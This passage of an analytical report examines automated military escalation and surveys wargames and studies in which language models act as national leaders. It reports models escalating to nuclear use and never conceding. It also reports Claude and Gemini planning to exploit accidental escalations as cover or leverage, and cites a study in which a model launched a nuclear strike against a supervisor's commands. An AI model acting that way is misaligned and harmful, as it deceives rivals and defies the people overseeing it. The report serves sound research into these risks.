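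Nobody has measured *k* for real forces, and it would not stay constant. It would fall as launchers were destroyed and rise if commanders responded to the first attacks by loosening the rules. The few known incidents suggest low values. When an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar in 2003, the exchange ended after one shot, but the pilot was human and the radar belonged to friendly forces.

### RAND's wargame

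*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame in which China faced the United States and its allies, including Japan and South Korea. It was set in a future East Asia where both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. The players chose how much autonomy to give their systems, and some used these settings to signal resolve.

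In the wargame, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's article, China announced that it would impose its will on the region. The United States used a cyberattack to cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's central AI adviser, but this had little effect because the carrier was not very modern. China then only watched as American and Japanese warships with fully autonomous missile defences held exercises near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims.

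Next, China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The American side could not see the purpose, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot some down. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths of the game. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on the fleets near the Senkakus. The allies withdrew and China declared victory, but the American side said it would have considered attacking China's carriers if play had continued.

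RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation in the game. In the sequence above, however, misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much as speed. The Americans could not interpret the one-ship blockade, and China may have thought that sinking uncrewed craft carried little risk. The fully autonomous missile defences did not trigger any escalation, although they look like the most obvious starting point for a flash war.

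RAND also compared the mixtures of people and machines on each side. It judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, because people can reconsider and losing a machine creates less pressure to retaliate. The allies were closer to this arrangement than China, which was closer to having machines make many of the decisions while people were in the line of fire. But the allies' caution also let China decide when to escalate, and RAND also noted that crewed forces may deter an enemy better. Replacing crews with drones may therefore make a crisis easier to calm but also make an enemy more willing to start one.

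One game cannot show that the mixture caused the outcome, because the two sides also had different goals, equipment and players. Another Chinese team might never have tried a blockade. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes these as common weaknesses of wargames, which usually have few runs and many uncontrolled variables. It adds that games give players a strong bias toward action. A wargame would be dull if players waited for weeks, as a government can in a real crisis.

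### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can repeat a game much more cheaply if language models play it. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one model lead eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. They ran each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, ten times in each of three scenarios, for 150 games in all.

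"Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" tested five language models in simulated conflicts between nations and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the two simulated weeks. In the scenario with no initial attack, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.2 percent of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7 percent, and once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason.

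These models are now mainly of historical interest. The scoring may make the opening moves look worse than they were, because a single act of posturing scores 4 and a country needs two peaceful gestures to cancel it out. More troubling, in some games the score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict when this would happen.

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, asked whether users could prevent this without technical skill. They ran the same game with a small model, Mistral-7B, ten times for each change they tested:

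| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Instruction to weigh risks against goals | 4.61 | 28% |
| Much less randomness in the model's answers | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Nuclear attacks disappeared with the last instruction, which added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They describe Mistral-7B as a hard test because it had little safety training. Yet its starting score of 6.37 was lower than the 9.78 that Rivera and colleagues reported for GPT-4 in the same scenario, so the test may have been easier than Elbaum and Panter expected. They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, and a model that gives in to every demand would score very well. Adding a different sentence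 to the prompt might also double escalation, if one sentence can halve it.

The strategist Kenneth Payne ran the most elaborate of these games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns, with one player leading each of two nuclear powers. Each pair of different models played six games, and each model played once against itself. On every turn, both sides moved simultaneously. Each announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had made the choice knew it was an accident.

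| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Tactical weapons here are those meant for military targets in the disputed area. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because of the accident rule. It had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and a large but limited nuclear campaign in the other. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war.

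No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear moves. Deadlines apparently had a large effect on GPT-5.2, which used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

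A larger test found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, collected about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions from eight models. In crisis scenarios, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 percent of answers, but nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent, and was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

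The two results are hard to compare, but the length of Payne's games may explain part of the difference. His games averaged about 16 turns. By a rough calculation, a model with a 1.9 percent chance of using nuclear weapons at each turn would do so at least once in about 26 percent of games that long, well below the 64 to 86 percent that Payne found. The rest of the difference may come from facing an opponent who also escalates, from Payne's scenarios, or from his games having winners, since a model that treats the exercise as a contest has little reason to surrender.

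Studies also disagree on whether language models are more aggressive than people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne summarises the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that they can be. But in a game about Taiwan, described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the human team consistently raised the stakes and signalled that it was willing to confront China directly, while the AI team played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation.

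### Judgment and fixed automation

None of these games simulates the strait in the opening example. A ship's automatic defences compare a radar track with fixed criteria and fire if the track meets them. They do not read a description of a crisis, think about their reputation or choose among 30 options. They are dangerous because they will repeat the same error whenever the same conditions arise.

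Language models have nearly the opposite problem, because their answers to the same question can vary. When Jensen and colleagues asked each model the same question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis prompts. Some of this variation came from a randomness setting, which users can turn down, as Elbaum and Panter did. But the answers also depended on details a user might not think important. Jensen and colleagues cite research by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

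The language-model games are therefore evidence about AI advisers, which would matter once leaders learned of a clash and asked what to do. An adviser that never suggests a concession could turn a short exchange of fire into a longer war, even if a person made every decision. Models may also disobey orders. According to Fujimoto and Benz, a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models in simulations and found cases in which a model launched a nuclear strike against a supervisor's commands.

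To study a flash war directly, researchers would have to connect both sides' real software in one simulator, but rivals will not share it. Each side could still test its own weapons against copies of themselves and against its best guesses about the enemy's rules. These tests might at least show whether *k* is above 1 in some common situation.

### The case for doubting flash war

Sceptics can point out that most of the automatic systems in this report's cases protect a ship or base from something coming toward it. A cascade also requires automated counterattacks, and governments have good reasons not to automate those. Leaders want to choose when to go to war, and they can usually wait a day to retaliate.

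Nuclear forces offer some support for this view. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that nuclear states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways if they are confident in their second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive an attack and allow them to retaliate. Such a state loses little by waiting to adopt AI. But the argument also implies that states with vulnerable forces have more reason to automate, and those states would be the most nervous in a crisis.

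Automation can also give leaders more time. If a missile defence stops an attack, leaders have fewer deaths to avenge and can spend hours finding out what happened. If the other side destroys a drone instead of a crewed aircraft, leaders can decide to ignore it. RAND's judgment about mixtures of people and machines supports this, although in its wargame attacks on uncrewed craft also led to the sinking of a crewed submarine. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, discusses earlier work by Panter on a "moral hazard" in which decision-makers take bigger risks when they do not personally bear the consequences.

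Governments may also give up some control on purpose. Payne cites survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat can be more credible when an automated system backs it, because people have less power to call it off. Leaders in a crisis could find that added credibility attractive. In *Disrupting Deterrence*, a RAND study of eight technologies, Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues judge that interacting kinds of automation carry "very significant risks" for deterrence. This is an expert assessment based largely on existing literature.

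The sceptics are probably right that a long, fully automated war between today's forces is unlikely, since it would require automated counterattacks on both sides. Their argument is weaker for a short exchange, in which two or three automated shots could kill a crew. Leaders would then have to respond to deaths that nobody had intended, and their response might lead to war even if they had full control of their forces.

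### Hotlines, shared rules and automatic pauses

A hotline lets leaders ask each other what is happening. It is too slow to interrupt a two-minute exchange, but it could help prevent the next one. The harder problem is that leaders may not believe the answer. The Soviet Union had a hotline to Washington in 1983, when Petrov's computer showed five missiles. Scharre points out that a call would have settled little, because the United States would have denied an attack whether or not it had launched one.

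It is equally easy to claim that a shot was an accident, and Payne's games illustrate why a rival might doubt it. Claude's reasoning was that an accidental escalation, which its opponent could not recognise as one, might provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. Gemini's plan was to use the reputation for recklessness that its own accident had created. People could think of the same tricks. An apology is more convincing if the side making it visibly accepts a military disadvantage, such as by recalling its drones or holding fire after taking a hit.

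Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft could prevent the ambiguous contact that starts an escalation. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the Hoover Institution at Stanford ran a tabletop game on such rules. Tom Shugart of CNAS, who convened it, considers the existing rules for ships and aircraft inadequate, ambiguous or inapplicable to uncrewed craft, according to Breaking Defense (2024). The participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules even if China refused them, or accepted them and then cheated.

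The reply model helps explain why this could make sense. If the two sides have different values of *k*, the size of the exchange is multiplied by the product of the two values over each pair of rounds. Suppose China's systems make 1.5 replies per attack and the American ones make 0.5. The product is 0.75, so the exchange dies out even though only one side shows restraint. If China's figure were 3, however, the American figure would have to be below one third for the exchange to die out.

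An automatic pause works the same way. A navy could program its drones to stop after one counterattack until a person approves more. The rule should cover only counterattacks, so that the ships can keep shooting down incoming missiles. The navy would still miss the chance to destroy enemy launchers early, which may be a serious loss in a real attack but a small one if the first shot was a mistake.

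It is difficult to decide whether to publish a rule that makes automated forces pause. Publishing it might persuade a rival to loosen its own red lines, but also shows the rival how to exploit the delay. The pause can still break a cascade of escalation if it is kept secret, though it won't reassure anyone beforehand. Rules about behaviour, such as how close a drone may come to a warship, are easier to trust than a software setting because the other side can check by radar whether the drone obeys them.

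Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for treaties on military AI. They recommend confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. These measures still need some goodwill, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads expired in February 2026. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those promises do not cover the conventional missiles and drones that a flash war would probably begin with.
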